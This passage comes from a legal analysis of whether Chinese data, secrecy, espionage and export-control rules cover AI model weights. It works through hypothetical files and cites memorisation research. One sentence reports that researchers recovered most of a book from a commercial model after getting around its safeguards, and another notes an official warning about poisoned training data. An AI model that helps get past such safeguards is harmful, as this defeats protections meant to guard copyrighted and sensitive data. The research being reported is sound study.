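CADE's *China releases updated guidelines on data outbound security management* reports that the CAC's guidance draws on GB/T 43697-2024 as well as the regulation's definition. Officials began work on a separate identification standard in 2021 and published three drafts in 2022, but never issued it. Instead they put the criteria into Annex G of GB/T 43697-2024, which took effect in October 2024, according to CISTEC, a Japanese centre on security export controls. The standard is only recommended, but anyone who applies it has to use the annex, which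 is "normative".

One factor in Annex G is whether data relate to China's scientific and technological strength, its international competitiveness or items under export control. The examples include source code, important parameters, and data on how controlled items are designed or made. Model weights fit some of these examples better than others.

Model weights are not source code, because a training run calculates them and no programmer writes them. The developer's training software is source code, but a thief who took only the weights would not have it.

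A regulator could apply "important parameters" to weights without stretching the term's ordinary meaning, because the Chinese word for parameters, 参数, is also the usual word for the numbers in a model. But nothing in the annex requires this reading. The term appears alongside chip layouts, technical plans and test reports, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of engineering settings, such as the temperature at which a factory treats an alloy.

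The example about controlled items fits weights less well, because weights let someone run a model but do not describe how to build one. The developer's notes on training methods would fit better. But the annex's examples illustrate a broader factor, and a regulator could find that one of China's largest models affects the country's technological strength without relying on any single example.

The standard also generally excludes data that affect only the organisation itself or individual citizens from important data. As with the MLPS grade, this favours the developer if file A is only as good as published models, and it applies even more strongly to file B. For file C, whether the grid records are important data does not settle whether the weights are.

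### Training data or models in the free trade zone lists?

Since March 2024, China's free trade zones have been able to publish "negative lists" of data that companies may not send abroad without an official procedure. Companies in a zone can freely export any data that officials have confirmed are not on its list. Tianjin published the first list in May 2024. Beijing's followed in August, and Geopolitechs (2024) considered it more favourable to business.

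The AI section of Beijing Municipal Government's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024) is headed "AI training data", but its first entry is broader. It covers high-value sensitive data that companies collect or generate in research and development and that relate to the industry's competitiveness. The examples include "foundation model data" (基础模型数据). The 2025 edition, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）*, uses the same wording.

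| Entry | What it names | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| AI services, in the annex to the 2024 management measures | Training data, algorithm source code, key component data and control programs | Must be capable of affecting national security and the public interest |
| AI training data, in the 2024 and 2025 lists | Algorithm source code, key component data, control programs, foundation model data and test data | Notes confine the section to exports of training data |
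| Self-driving vehicles, in the 2025 list | Algorithm files, source code, algorithm parameters and training data | Applies only to companies in that industry |

"Foundation model data" could mean either the weights of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt for many uses, or the data used to build one. The surrounding words support the first reading, since the entry also lists source code and control programs, which are not training data, and covers data that a company generates as well as data it collects. But the notes support the second reading. One limits the section to exports of training data, and another defines training data as the important data and personal information in the input samples used to train a model.

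The self-driving entry supports the narrower reading. It lists algorithm parameters (算法参数) separately from training data, which suggests that the drafters would have named parameters in other entries if they had meant to cover trained models there. A self-driving company in Beijing should therefore assume that its more valuable weights may be on the list. A language model developer can reasonably argue that its weights are not, but it would be risky to export them based on that argument alone.

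The focus on training data may also reflect what companies wanted to do in 2024. Geopolitechs describes a way around American limits on advanced chips, in which a Chinese company sends training data abroad, trains a model there and brings the parameters back. The company's difficulty is in exporting the data, since it imports the weights rather than exporting them.

Beijing also changed how its data rules relate to export control. The 2024 list classed data about technologies in the technology export catalogue as important data, unless the company needed an export licence. The 2025 edition drops this entry from the AI section and tells companies to follow the export laws for such material.

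The lists apply only to eligible companies. Beijing's 2024 management measures cover organisations registered in the free trade zone, which has sites in Haidian, Chaoyang and several other districts. Under the measures, officials use a sector regulator's criteria if any exist and the zone's own reference rules if not. A developer in Shenzhen could use Beijing's list as a clue to official thinking, but the list doesn't determine whether the developer's files are important data.

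### The no-notice rule

Companies had long complained that they could not know which of their data were important. The CAC responded in a Q&A on 30 May 2025, summarised in China Briefing's *Cross-Border Data Transfers Official Q&A (II)* (2025). A company does not commit a violation by failing to identify or declare important data if nobody has published identification rules for its field and no authority has told it to declare such data. Loeb & Loeb's *China's CAC Answers Questions on Cross-Border Data Transfer* (2025) calls this a safe harbor from administrative penalties.

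The rule for transfers abroad is simpler and has a firmer legal basis. Under Article 37 of the network data regulation, a company does not need a security assessment for important data unless the authorities have notified it that its data is important or publicly designated the data as such. This exemption covers companies that have identified and declared their data as the rules require. Zhou and colleagues put less weight on this condition and say that a company without a notice or public designation generally need not apply.

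The safe harbor for identification rests only on the CAC's published answers. Arnold & Porter's *China Clarifies Cross-Border Data Transfer Rules* (2025) describes a similar set of answers from April 2025 as not legally binding, but a guide to the CAC's attitude. The CAC probably wouldn't fine a company for relying on its advice, but the police and the state security authorities also enforce data security law and have not offered the same safe harbor.

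### Where this leaves file A today

Suppose the developer of A is based outside any free trade zone and has received no notice. The safe harbor may still not cover it, because its field may already have rules, even though no regulator has published any specifically for AI models. An industrial guideline, YD/T 4981-2024, covers 20 sectors, including software and IT services. According to Zhou and colleagues, its criteria include AI security, data linked to industrial competitiveness, and source code for export-controlled products.

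A company that trains and sells language models would probably count as a software business. It should therefore list its data, including its checkpoints, compare them with the guideline's criteria and file any important data with its regulator. Weights do not appear in the criteria as Zhou and colleagues describe them, so the developer could still conclude that A is not important data. It would be in a much better position with a written record of its reasons than if it had never considered the question.

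Until an authority confirms that A is important data, the developer can treat it as general data. The developer has to keep the file secure but does not have to submit the yearly report or meet the other special duties. It can also send A abroad without the CAC's security assessment, provided no public designation covers the file. If the developer were registered in Beijing's zone, a regulator could argue that the published list was itself a public designation. Whether or not it needs the assessment, the developer may need a technology export licence.

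A notice could arrive later, giving the developer two months to apply for a security assessment if it wanted to continue sending the data abroad. This works badly for weights, because a single transfer gives the recipient the whole model. If the developer had already copied A to a customer in Singapore, the customer would still have it after a notice arrived the following month. The procedure works reasonably well for repeated transfers, such as a hospital sending records to a foreign partner every week, because officials can stop the later ones.

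The place of training may also matter, because the duty to obtain an assessment covers important data that a company collects or generates in its operations in mainland China. If the developer had trained A in Singapore and kept it there, it could argue that it had generated the weights abroad and never exported them. Any important data it had sent from the mainland for the training would still have needed an assessment.

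### Why lawyers advise more caution

In Chambers, Fangda Partners warns that high-technology data relevant to national security are "highly likely to be deemed important data" if they are not already state secrets. It expects enforcement action against companies that send such data abroad without approval or a prescribed risk assessment. This seems hard to reconcile with the CAC's reassurance that companies that have not received a notice need not worry.

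The disagreement is partly about timing. The CAC describes a company's liability before anyone has designated its data, whereas Fangda predicts what regulators will decide once they examine the data. Both could be right about A, because the developer might owe no special duties today and still receive a notice as soon as officials learned what the model could do. Fangda's examples are critical minerals, supply chain chokepoints and key components, so applying its warning to weights is a modest extrapolation.

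A notice may also be hard for outsiders to see. China Briefing reports that some departments communicate their rules in meetings or internal documents. Officials could have privately told a leading developer that its weights are important data without its competitors or foreign customers knowing.

By March 2025 the CAC had completed 298 security assessments, 44 of which involved important data, according to Loeb & Loeb. DLA Piper's *China CAC publishes official Q&As for cross-border data transfer regulation* (2025) reports that seven of the 44, or about 16 percent, failed. Refusal is far from automatic, but companies that expected a refusal may never have applied. Approval for business records is also weak evidence of how officials would treat a file that contains an entire model.

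A developer also cannot apply for an assessment just as a precaution. According to Chambers, an applicant under the CAC's rules should already know that a regulator or a published rule has classified its data as important. The developer can ask its sector regulator about A before sending the file abroad, but the regulator may respond with a formal notice that A is important data.

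## Whether a model takes on the status of its training data

A regulator has listed the power-grid records behind file C as important data, but nobody has listed the model that the developer tuned on them. A lawyer who wanted to extend the records' status to the model could argue as follows:

1. The grid records are controlled data.
2. Training stores some of the records in the weights.
3. Anyone who sends the weights abroad therefore sends some of the records abroad.

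If this inheritance argument is right, the developer would need the CAC's security assessment before giving C to a foreign customer, even if the records never leave the developer's servers. It would also have to meet the duties for important data for every copy of C in China. The first premise is true of C by assumption, and the third follows from the second. The second is a factual claim that researchers have tested on other models.

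### How much text the weights keep

A model can assign such a high probability to each next word of a training passage that it reproduces the passage, even though training does not copy documents into the weights file. Researchers call this memorisation, and they usually test for it by giving the model the start of a known text and checking how it continues.

Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used the weights to calculate how likely a model was to continue a 50-token prompt from a book with the exact next 50 tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book, but for only 0.13 percent of *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel. They also found that even the largest models had not memorised most books.

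In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and Liang (2026) tested commercial models without access to the weights. They recovered 95.8 percent of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. They recovered 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro without getting around its safeguards, and only about 4 percent from GPT-4.1.

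These results probably overstate the risk for most controlled data. Copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, whereas a grid log may appear in the training data only once. Meter readings are also harder to memorise than prose because each number is hard to predict from the one before.

Fine-tuning is closer to the case of C. It comes late in training, and developers often train on the same small dataset several times. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) recovered significant amounts of the data used in the last stages of training. They estimated that ordinary text matching would have missed at least nine-tenths of it, because many outputs reworded the originals slightly. A regulator who searched C's outputs only for exact copies of grid records could therefore miss many reworded ones.

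The amount of data a model can memorise is also limited. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in small models trained on random data, which can only be memorised. If that figure held for a model as large as C, its 2.4 trillion parameters could store about 1.1 terabytes. At roughly four bytes per token, A's general training text comes to about 160 terabytes and the grid records to about 20 gigabytes. The weights could therefore hold all the grid records but only a small part of the general text. This estimate is rough because the largest model in the experiment had about 1.5 billion parameters, and it does not show what C actually stored.

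Courts have faced the same question in copyright cases. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which simple prompts could extract. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of its training photographs, because it did not store them. Neither ruling binds a Chinese regulator, but together they suggest that the answer depends on evidence about the particular model. The second premise may hold for C but not for a model trained on the same records once among trillions of other tokens.

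### Ability without the text

A regulator might worry about C even if nobody could extract a single record from it. The model may have learned from the grid data which combinations of faults spread from one region to another, and an attacker would find that more useful than an old voltage log. On this view, the developer should guard C because of what it can do, which tests for memorised text don't measure.

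*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives some support for tracing a model's abilities to its training data. The researchers removed text on biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked much of the dangerous knowledge and resisted attempts to restore it through up to 300 million tokens of further training on such text. Their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. Controlled data can therefore significantly affect what a model can do, whether or not the model repeats the data.

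The status of a model's training data is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is. A developer could train a capable hacking model entirely on public code, without any important data. It could also tune a model on important data and only make it better at writing maintenance reports. The second model is the greater concern under the inheritance argument, but the first would be under a rule based on ability.

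### The two entries in the draft export rules

Announcement No. 48 would make the inheritance argument less important for exports, because it would control some models based on their training data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal quotes one entry in the annex as covering large models that provide services after training on China's core data (利用我国核心数据训练后提供服务的大模型). Nobody could export these models. Under a matching entry, exporting models trained on important data would require a licence. The firm points out that these controls could apply even if the weights were exported without the raw data.

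The important-data entry has two exemptions. One applies if the data are lawfully available to the public. The other applies if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of the data used and the developer meets further conditions, which Jincheng Tongda & Neal list with an "etc." at the end:

- The important data have not substantially improved the ability to research and develop core technology in the field concerned.
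- The developer has taken the necessary security measures.
- The model does not reproduce important data in its output.

The drafters seem to have accepted part of both arguments, since the condition on output deals with memorised text and the one on research and development deals with ability. ChinaTalk's analysis of the draft counts the training-data controls among those concerned mainly with state security rather than intellectual property.

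Neither exemption applies to core data. On a literal reading, a single leaked core-data document among the huge number of web pages used to train a model could bar the model from export. The ministries probably do not intend this, but the published accounts of the entry mention no minimum amount. National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) says that models trained on core data would not qualify for the easier procedures, such as automatic licences, that the draft offers for restricted technology.

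The status of foreign access through an API is less clear. The commerce ministry's answers, as reprinted by IT之家, place API and app access outside the controls for "restricted" models and do not mention prohibited ones. A developer could argue that an API customer receives no technology, whatever the model's category. But relying on that argument without asking the ministry would be unwise, because the core-data entry refers to models that provide services.

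Accounts differ on how the important-data entry relates to the draft's separate thresholds for computing power, size and ranking. The Straits Times describes a control on models trained on important data "and containing at least 2 trillion parameters". Akin, National Law Review, Jincheng Tongda & Neal and *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) all treat training on important data as enough for control by itself. The law firms' reading is more convincing, because Jincheng Tongda & Neal explain that the 0.1 percent exemption lifts only the important-data control, not the thresholds. The difference matters most for small models. A developer that tuned a 10-billion-parameter model on the grid records would need a licence on the law firms' reading but not on the newspaper's.

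The scope of the core-data entry is also somewhat uncertain. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes it as a ban on exporting the "core technologies" of such models, which could include training code as well as weights, while the law firms refer only to the models.

### File C and the 0.1 percent

C would need an export licence in any case because it has 2.4 trillion parameters. The exemption would still matter to the developer, which would rather defend an application on one ground than two. It would also determine whether a smaller model tuned on the same records needed a licence.

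The grid records are plainly not public, so the developer would have to rely on the 0.1 percent exemption. Whether C meets the limit depends on what the developer counts:

| What the developer counts | Important data | All data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything used to train A and then C | 5 billion tokens | 40.005 trillion | 0.0125% |
| The same, counting nine passes over the grid records | 45 billion | 40.045 trillion | 0.11% |
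| The fine-tuning data only | 5 billion | 5 billion | 100% |
| The fine-tuning data, after adding 1 trillion general tokens | 5 billion | 1.005 trillion | 0.5% |

The developer would prefer the first row. It can argue that C is one model, that nearly all the information in C comes from A's training, and that the draft refers to the data used to train a model rather than to the last stage of training. But this method favours the largest developers. A company with a training set of 40 trillion tokens could add about 40 billion tokens of important data and stay within the limit. A smaller company that tuned a model trained on 4 trillion tokens would exceed the limit with the same 5 billion grid tokens.

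A regulator could reply that the developer turned A into C using only important data, and that A's training came before the step that concerns the state. GB/T 45652-2025, a Chinese national standard on the security of training data for generative AI, gives this view some support because it has separate clauses for pre-training data and fine-tuning data. But the standard is only recommended, and the accounts of the draft don't connect it to the 0.1 percent.

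China has used the same percentage before and defined it more clearly. According to Mondaq's *PRC Announces New Export Controls On Rare Earth And Battery Materials* (2025), controls on certain foreign-made goods applied if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. An exporter could work that out from invoices. Training data have no such obvious measure, and the share could depend on whether the developer counted tokens, files or bytes.

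If the ministry accepts the first row, the condition on research and development may be the hardest to meet, because the developer tuned C on grid data to make it better at grid work. The developer can argue that C has not advanced anyone's core technology if it only sorts fault reports, but the exemption probably fails if C helps engineers design control systems that A could not design. The developer could compare A and C on the same engineering tasks, but the published accounts give no threshold for a substantial improvement.

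The security condition is hard to meet for a model that leaves the developer's control. A separate draft from the National Data Bureau, reported in etnet's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* (2026), would have AI companies set up emergency procedures and complaint channels, and would count reasonable precautions in their favour if something went wrong. Such measures work for a service the company runs itself, but a foreign customer with C's weights could remove any filter on the model's output.

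For the same reason, the developer should turn the filters off and test whether C reproduces grid records, including close paraphrases and nearly correct readings as well as exact copies. Finding none would show only that the methods tried had failed to extract any.

If the grid company's records were core data, the developer could not export C, whatever the percentage. The developer would not need a licence for file B, even if B was trained on important data, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. According to National Law Review, this exclusion does not cover a first release, so the developer could not avoid the rule for C by publishing it.

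### Proving what went into a model

A company can prove the share most easily with records it made during training. These records would list each dataset's source, legal class, token count and number of training passes, and include a digital fingerprint of each file so that nobody could swap it unnoticed later. A developer that did not label important data at the start would struggle to reconstruct this list for 40 trillion tokens.

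A regulator cannot check the figure by looking at the weights. Membership inference tests estimate whether a given text was in a model's training data. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found that even strong tests scored below 0.7 under realistic conditions, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a test might raise suspicion about a dataset but could not tell 0.05 percent from 0.2 percent.

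The owner of the grid records could add a few invented entries before sharing them. If C later completed one of these entries, that would be good evidence that the developer had trained it on the records, but not of how much of them it had used. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a stronger check, in which the developer gives its data and checkpoints to an inspector, who reruns parts of the training and compares the results. This would be expensive for a model of C's size, and the inspector would need access to the important data.

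The temporary registration duty already applies to exports of the listed technologies. The commerce ministry expects exporters to decide for themselves whether a technology is covered, so for now companies classify their own models. ChinaTalk lists the recipient, end use and secrecy grade among the items on the registration form, but does not mention a question about training data.

The published accounts of the draft leave several cases open. A developer might train on artificial grid logs that it generated from the real ones, or distil C into a smaller model that is not itself trained on the records. A regulator might also classify a dataset as important only after a developer has trained on it. The developer could then remove the data from the weights only by retraining the model or using unproven unlearning methods.

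## Weights as state secrets and as targets of espionage

The State Secrets Law imposes stricter controls than the rules on important data. Staff may need permission to copy a classified file or to travel abroad. The law dates from 1988, and the legislature last revised it in February 2024, effective 1 May.

### How information becomes a state secret

Under Article 2 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), a state secret is a matter with a vital bearing on national security and interests. Officials must also have identified it through a legal procedure and restricted it to certain people for a set period. Even the most valuable company model in China would not be a state secret unless officials had followed this procedure.

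Article 13 of the State Secrets Law covers secrets in major policy decisions, defence, foreign affairs, economic and social development, science and technology, and state security and criminal investigation. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection can add other matters. Most weights would fit best under science and technology, though a model that guides missiles would come under defence. Weights in any category can be state secrets only if leaking them could harm national security or interests. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept the original definition.

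Officials apply this test through catalogues. For each field, the secrecy administration, often with the ministry responsible, lists the specific matters that are secret, their grade and how long they may stay secret. The Central Military Commission does the same for military secrets. The secrecy administration's 2025 classification rules (*国家秘密定密管理规定*) allow for catalogues that are themselves secret, so a private developer may be unable to check whether a catalogue mentions AI models.

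The official handling a matter proposes its secrecy grade, how long it should stay secret and who may know it. A designated classification officer then approves the proposal and records the legal basis. The grades and time limits appear in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024), which reproduces the Chinese text.

| Grade | Harm that a leak would cause | Usual maximum period | State bodies that can assign it |
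|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Exceptionally serious | 30 years | Central and provincial |
| Secret (机密) | Serious | 20 years | Central, provincial and city-level |
| Confidential (秘密) | Ordinary | 10 years | Central, provincial and city-level |

The responsible body must mark the file and whatever it is stored on. A drive marked "机密★5年", for example, holds material classified as secret for five years. If marking is impractical, the body must give the people concerned written notice. If the body sets no period, the maximum in the table applies.

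A model could be obsolete long before even a ten-year classification ends. Officials must review their secrets every year and declassify any whose disclosure would no longer do harm. They can also set a condition for declassification, such as the publication of a comparable model.

### Could officials classify file A?

No official has classified A and its developer has no authority to do so, so A is not a state secret even if the developer stamps it as one. Only state bodies at city level or above, and organisations they authorise in writing, can classify new secrets. An organisation can apply for this authority if it regularly produces state secrets, and the classification rules define "regularly" as an average of at least six a year over three years. A state body can also authorise a contractor to classify specific matters in its secret work.

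It is less clear whether a ministry could classify A. Article 29 of the classification rules forbids officials from classifying trade secrets, and A looks like one because it is unpublished, valuable and protected by its owner. *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that new regulations have explicitly protected data and algorithms as trade secrets since June 2026.

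But this bar probably stops officials only from using classification to protect purely commercial interests. The State Secrets Law ranks above the classification rules and requires officials to classify anything that meets its test. Under rules issued in 2010 for China's central state-owned enterprises, trade secrets could also become state secrets through the legal procedure.

State secrets in science and technology have their own detailed regulations. The 2015 version covers technology whose leak would reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology. A ministry could make a reasonable case for A on this ground if A were among the best models in the world, but the case would be weak if A were only as good as models anyone could download.

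File B is much easier, because officials may not classify anything that is already lawfully public or whose circulation they cannot control.

"Work secrets" are a separate category, lower than state secrets. They are matters that a state body, or an organisation that handles state secrets, produces or obtains while carrying out its functions, and that would have some adverse effect if leaked. A ministry's chatbot tuned on internal memos might qualify, but a private company's general-purpose model would not. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* presents the 2024 changes as clarifying the law rather than increasing the risk for business.

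### Models built for the state

A model can be secret from the start if a state body commissions it for secret work. Suppose the air force hires a developer to build a model that plans bombing missions. The air force would have to decide the project's secrecy grade and sign a secrecy agreement with the developer. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), which implements the State Secrets Law, requires officials to classify a secret when it comes into being, so they could not wait for the finished model if an early checkpoint already revealed the secret.

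The contractor must have existed for at least a year, have no criminal record and have had no leak in the past year. Its staff on the project must normally be Chinese nationals. Weapons research and the integration of classified computer systems also require a formal secrecy qualification. Many AI start-ups would have to reorganise before taking the work.

A model may also become secret because of its training data. An organisation that works with an existing secret must give new material the same grade if the material:

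- is identical to the secret;
- contains its key points;
- summarises, compiles or elaborates it;
- falls under a classification instruction from the body that created the secret.

This is called derived classification, and an organisation can do it without having the authority to classify information itself. The argument that a model inherits the status of its training data is therefore stronger here than under the important data rules. If a model can answer questions about the classified reports it was trained on, it is hard to deny that the model summarises or compiles them.

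A model that learned only the layout of the reports is the harder case. Under the classification rules, work on a secret does not need derived classification unless it summarises, compiles or elaborates the content. The developer could rely on this exception but would struggle to prove that the weights held none of the content. The body that owns the reports could also settle the matter by instructing the developer to classify the model.

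Classifying a modified copy of a model's weights does not make the original weights a state secret. If the developer fine-tuned a copy of A on air force documents, the copy might be top secret while A remained an ordinary commercial file.

The law also covers data that become secret only in combination. For example, load records for every substation could show an attacker which lines to cut, even though the record for any one substation may be harmless. If combined data meet the statutory test but no catalogue covers them, the organisation must protect them and ask the central body for its field to decide whether they are secret. File C might reveal the same pattern as the combined grid records, but the duty to protect and refer such data falls on state bodies and organisations that handle state secrets, so it is more likely to bind the grid company than the developer.

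### What classification would change

Classification would bring controls that an ordinary AI company does not have to apply:

| Area | Main rules |
|---|---|
| Storage and copies | Copies need approval, and each is controlled like the original. Top-secret material stays in approved facilities under a named custodian. |
| Networks | Only a classified system can hold the file. It needs an official test before use, and no internet connection is allowed without approved safeguards. |
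| Staff | The employer vets and trains people before they start. After they leave, their choice of jobs is restricted for a period. |
| Travel | Staff need approval to leave China, both during employment and in the restricted period afterwards. |
| Transfers abroad | Nobody may post or ship the storage device abroad. Carrying it out needs approval and is generally forbidden for top-secret material. |
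| Leaks | The organisation must report an actual or possible leak within 24 hours. |

These rules fill some gaps in the MLPS, including its lack of a limit on copies. They also give the state a say in who works on the model. Top-secret systems need a risk assessment every year, and lower-grade systems need one every two years.

The rules would be hard to follow in a large AI project. A training run spreads the weights across many servers and may save a new checkpoint every few hours, so requiring a signature for each copy would be unworkable. The developer would need a classified cluster with approved procedures for automatic copying. If officials classified A after training, the developer would also have to find every copy on its ordinary systems and move or destroy it.

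Classification would also destroy most of A's commercial value. The developer could not publish the weights, and it could hardly sell public API access from a system that must be kept off the internet. Officials therefore have good reason to leave commercial models unclassified, even ones they consider important. They could instead classify only a sensitive part, such as a military dataset or a training method, since the classification rules call for minimal and precise secrecy.

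Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says that the changes mainly affect government agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets. Baker McKenzie's *China further enhances state secrets protection* (2024) expects state secrets protection to become more relevant to high-tech businesses. It is already relevant to AI developers that sell abroad, because the export registration form includes a secrecy grade.

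### Espionage without a state secret

Espionage law can protect model weights even if nobody classifies them. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers the theft, illegal purchase and illegal supply of state secrets and intelligence. It also covers the same acts when they involve other documents, data or objects that concern national security or interests. Mondaq's *Data Protection And Cybersecurity Alert* (2023) says that the 2023 revision was the first to mention data this way. According to Pillsbury, information related to national security and interests now has the protection that state secrets already had.

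Suppose an engineer copies A and sells it to a foreign AI company. Most of the definition is easily met:

1. The buyer is a foreign organisation. It does not have to be an intelligence agency or work for one.
2. The engineer stole the file and provided it illegally, in collusion with the buyer.
3. The weights are data.
4. The data are related to national security or interests.

Only the last point is open to serious argument. The engineer could argue that A is a commercial product much like others on the market. The state security authorities could point to the model's size, its ability to find software flaws, or the government's plan to control exports of such models. "Interests" is a broad word, and Hogan Lovells' *China amends the Anti-Espionage Law* (2023) warns that certain key terms are undefined. The authorities would probably succeed if A were one of China's leading models.

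The case would be stronger for C because of its connection to the power grid. A foreign company that downloaded B from a public site would not have stolen or illegally bought anything.

Selling the weights to a Chinese competitor would normally be a trade secrets case, because this part of the definition of espionage requires a foreign party. If a foreign intelligence service broke into the developer's cluster, that would fall under a different clause, which covers any activity by an espionage organisation that endangers China's national security.

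When espionage does not amount to a crime, the Counterespionage Law allows up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to RMB 50,000 for an individual. If the illegal gains reach RMB 50,000, the fine is one to five times the gains. An engineer who received RMB 10 million for A could be fined up to RMB 50 million, though a sale that large would more likely lead to prosecution.

### The criminal offences

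Several offences in the Criminal Law could apply to the sale of A. They differ mainly in what a prosecutor has to prove about the file.

| Offence | What the prosecutor must show | Ordinary sentence | More serious cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying state secrets or intelligence abroad (Article 111) | A is a state secret or intelligence | 5–10 years | 10 years to life |
| Espionage (Article 110) | The engineer joined a spy organisation or accepted a task from it or its agent, and endangered national security | 10 years to life | The same range |
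| Supplying trade secrets abroad (Article 219-1) | A is a trade secret | Up to 5 years | More than 5 years |

For the gravest cases under the first two offences, Article 113 also allows the death penalty.

The trade secrets offence is the easiest to prove, because the developer can show that the weights were valuable and that it kept them confidential. Article 111 carries a heavier sentence but requires a state secret or "intelligence". In 2001, the Supreme People's Court interpreted "intelligence" as covering matters that concern national security and interests and that are not, or should not be, public. The weights of an unclassified model could qualify.

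The engineer could be convicted even if A carried no secrecy mark. Under the same interpretation, a court can convict someone who knew, or should have known, that unmarked material had a bearing on national security. The secrecy administration or its provincial office assesses the disputed material during the case and normally has 30 days to respond, which can be extended by another 30. Officials may therefore first consider whether A is intelligence after it has gone abroad.

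The case of Xue Feng illustrates this risk. In 2010, a Beijing court sentenced the American geologist to eight years in prison over the sale of a database on Chinese oil wells. His supporters said that officials had classified the database only after the sale. Model weights, like an oil database, are a commercial product that a government can see as strategic.

Chinese courts hear state secrets cases in private, so public reports don't reliably show whether anyone has faced similar charges over an AI model.

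The Ministry of State Security speaks more openly about risks from what goes into AI models than about the theft of weights. In August 2025 it warned of poisoned training data, and it has also told people not to put secrets into public AI tools. Officials gave a broader warning when the government issued the 2024 secrecy regulations. They said that digital secrets had made leaks and thefts more varied and harder to detect, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024).

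### Are these the strongest protections for weights?

There is a good case for treating model weights as state secrets and as targets of espionage. Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law are mostly modest fines for companies, whereas an engineer who sells weights abroad could face life in prison. Once officials have classified a model, they can impose controls on copies, staff and networks that no general AI rule requires.

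The state security authorities can also act before a theft. They can inspect a company's electronic equipment, order the company to fix dangerous weaknesses and seize the equipment if it does not. They can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if they think the person may, once abroad, harm national security or cause major losses to national interests. They need not show that the person has committed an offence, so they could use this power to restrict travel by AI staff who work on unclassified models.

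The objection is that most of this depends on official discretion. A developer cannot look up whether A is related to national interests, and may find out only when investigators arrive. It also has no clear instructions for storing the file. Every company has a general duty to take precautions against espionage, but the specific requirements, such as isolating sensitive premises and adopting technical protection, apply to "key entities vulnerable to espionage". Officials can order a company that neglects these duties to improve, call it in for a talk, warn it or criticize it publicly, but the law sets no fine for poor precautions alone.

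The objection is strongest for an unclassified model such as A. Heavy sentences may deter an engineer who lives in China with their family, but are much less likely to deter a foreign hacking unit that expects never to face a Chinese court. Prosecution also cannot recover the weights once the buyer has copied them. The objection is much weaker for a model built for the armed forces, because the controls on copies and networks apply from the beginning.

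The same vagueness can deter harmless work. A researcher may have the company's permission to send an early checkpoint of A to a colleague at a university in Singapore, and no intention of spying. But if officials later decided that the file was related to national security and that sending it was illegal, the researcher could face an espionage investigation. The safest course is to send nothing, even if the checkpoint is no better than models already available online.

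## Weights as technology that can be exported

Export control law, unlike espionage law, has published lists that a developer can check. China keeps two under separate laws, the technology export catalogue and the dual-use list. Neither list in force appears to name model weights, but the October 2026 draft would add some weights to the catalogue.

### Two lists under two laws

The catalogue rests on the Foreign Trade Law, which legislators revised in December 2025, effective 1 March 2026. Geopolitechs' *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation* compares the old and new articles. The old law gave 11 grounds for restricting trade in a technology, starting with national security and the public interest. Article 18 now adds a twelfth, "any other circumstances" that require a restriction, so the commerce ministry could list weights without showing that they are dangerous.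 Article 19 lets the state take "any necessary measures" in wartime, and now also in "other emergency situations in international relations".

The dual-use list is based on the Export Control Law and a 2024 State Council regulation. Many of its entries describe products by their technical parameters. In September 2024, for example, China began to control infrared cameras, radar and target-marking lasers for certain drones, according to a guide for equipment makers on Mondaq. The guide warns exporters that checking the catalogue is not enough, because a machine with built-in AI may need clearance under both laws.

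| | Technology export catalogue | Dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Technologies that the ministries have listed as prohibited or restricted | Goods, technologies and services with civil and military uses, and related technical data |
| What counts as an export | A transfer from inside China to outside it | The same, plus supply by a Chinese person or organisation to a foreign one |
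| Who licenses | Provincial commerce departments, after a technical review with the science authorities | The Ministry of Commerce |
| Fine for an unlicensed export | 1–5 times the illegal gains, or up to RMB 500,000 if the gains are smaller than that | 5–10 times the illegal turnover, or RMB 500,000–5 million if the turnover is below RMB 500,000 |
| Power to act outside the list | The ministry can temporarily restrict an unlisted technology with State Council approval | Temporary controls for up to two years, and a licence duty for unlisted items with dangerous end uses |

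The revision raised the fines under the Foreign Trade Law. If a developer sold restricted weights for RMB 20 million and officials treated the whole price as illegal gains, the fine would now be RMB 20–100 million. For a dual-use item sold at the same price, the fine could be RMB 100–200 million. A developer that published restricted weights for free might have no illegal gains. Its fine would then be at most RMB 500,000, up from RMB 50,000 before the revision, which is still a weak deterrent for a large company.

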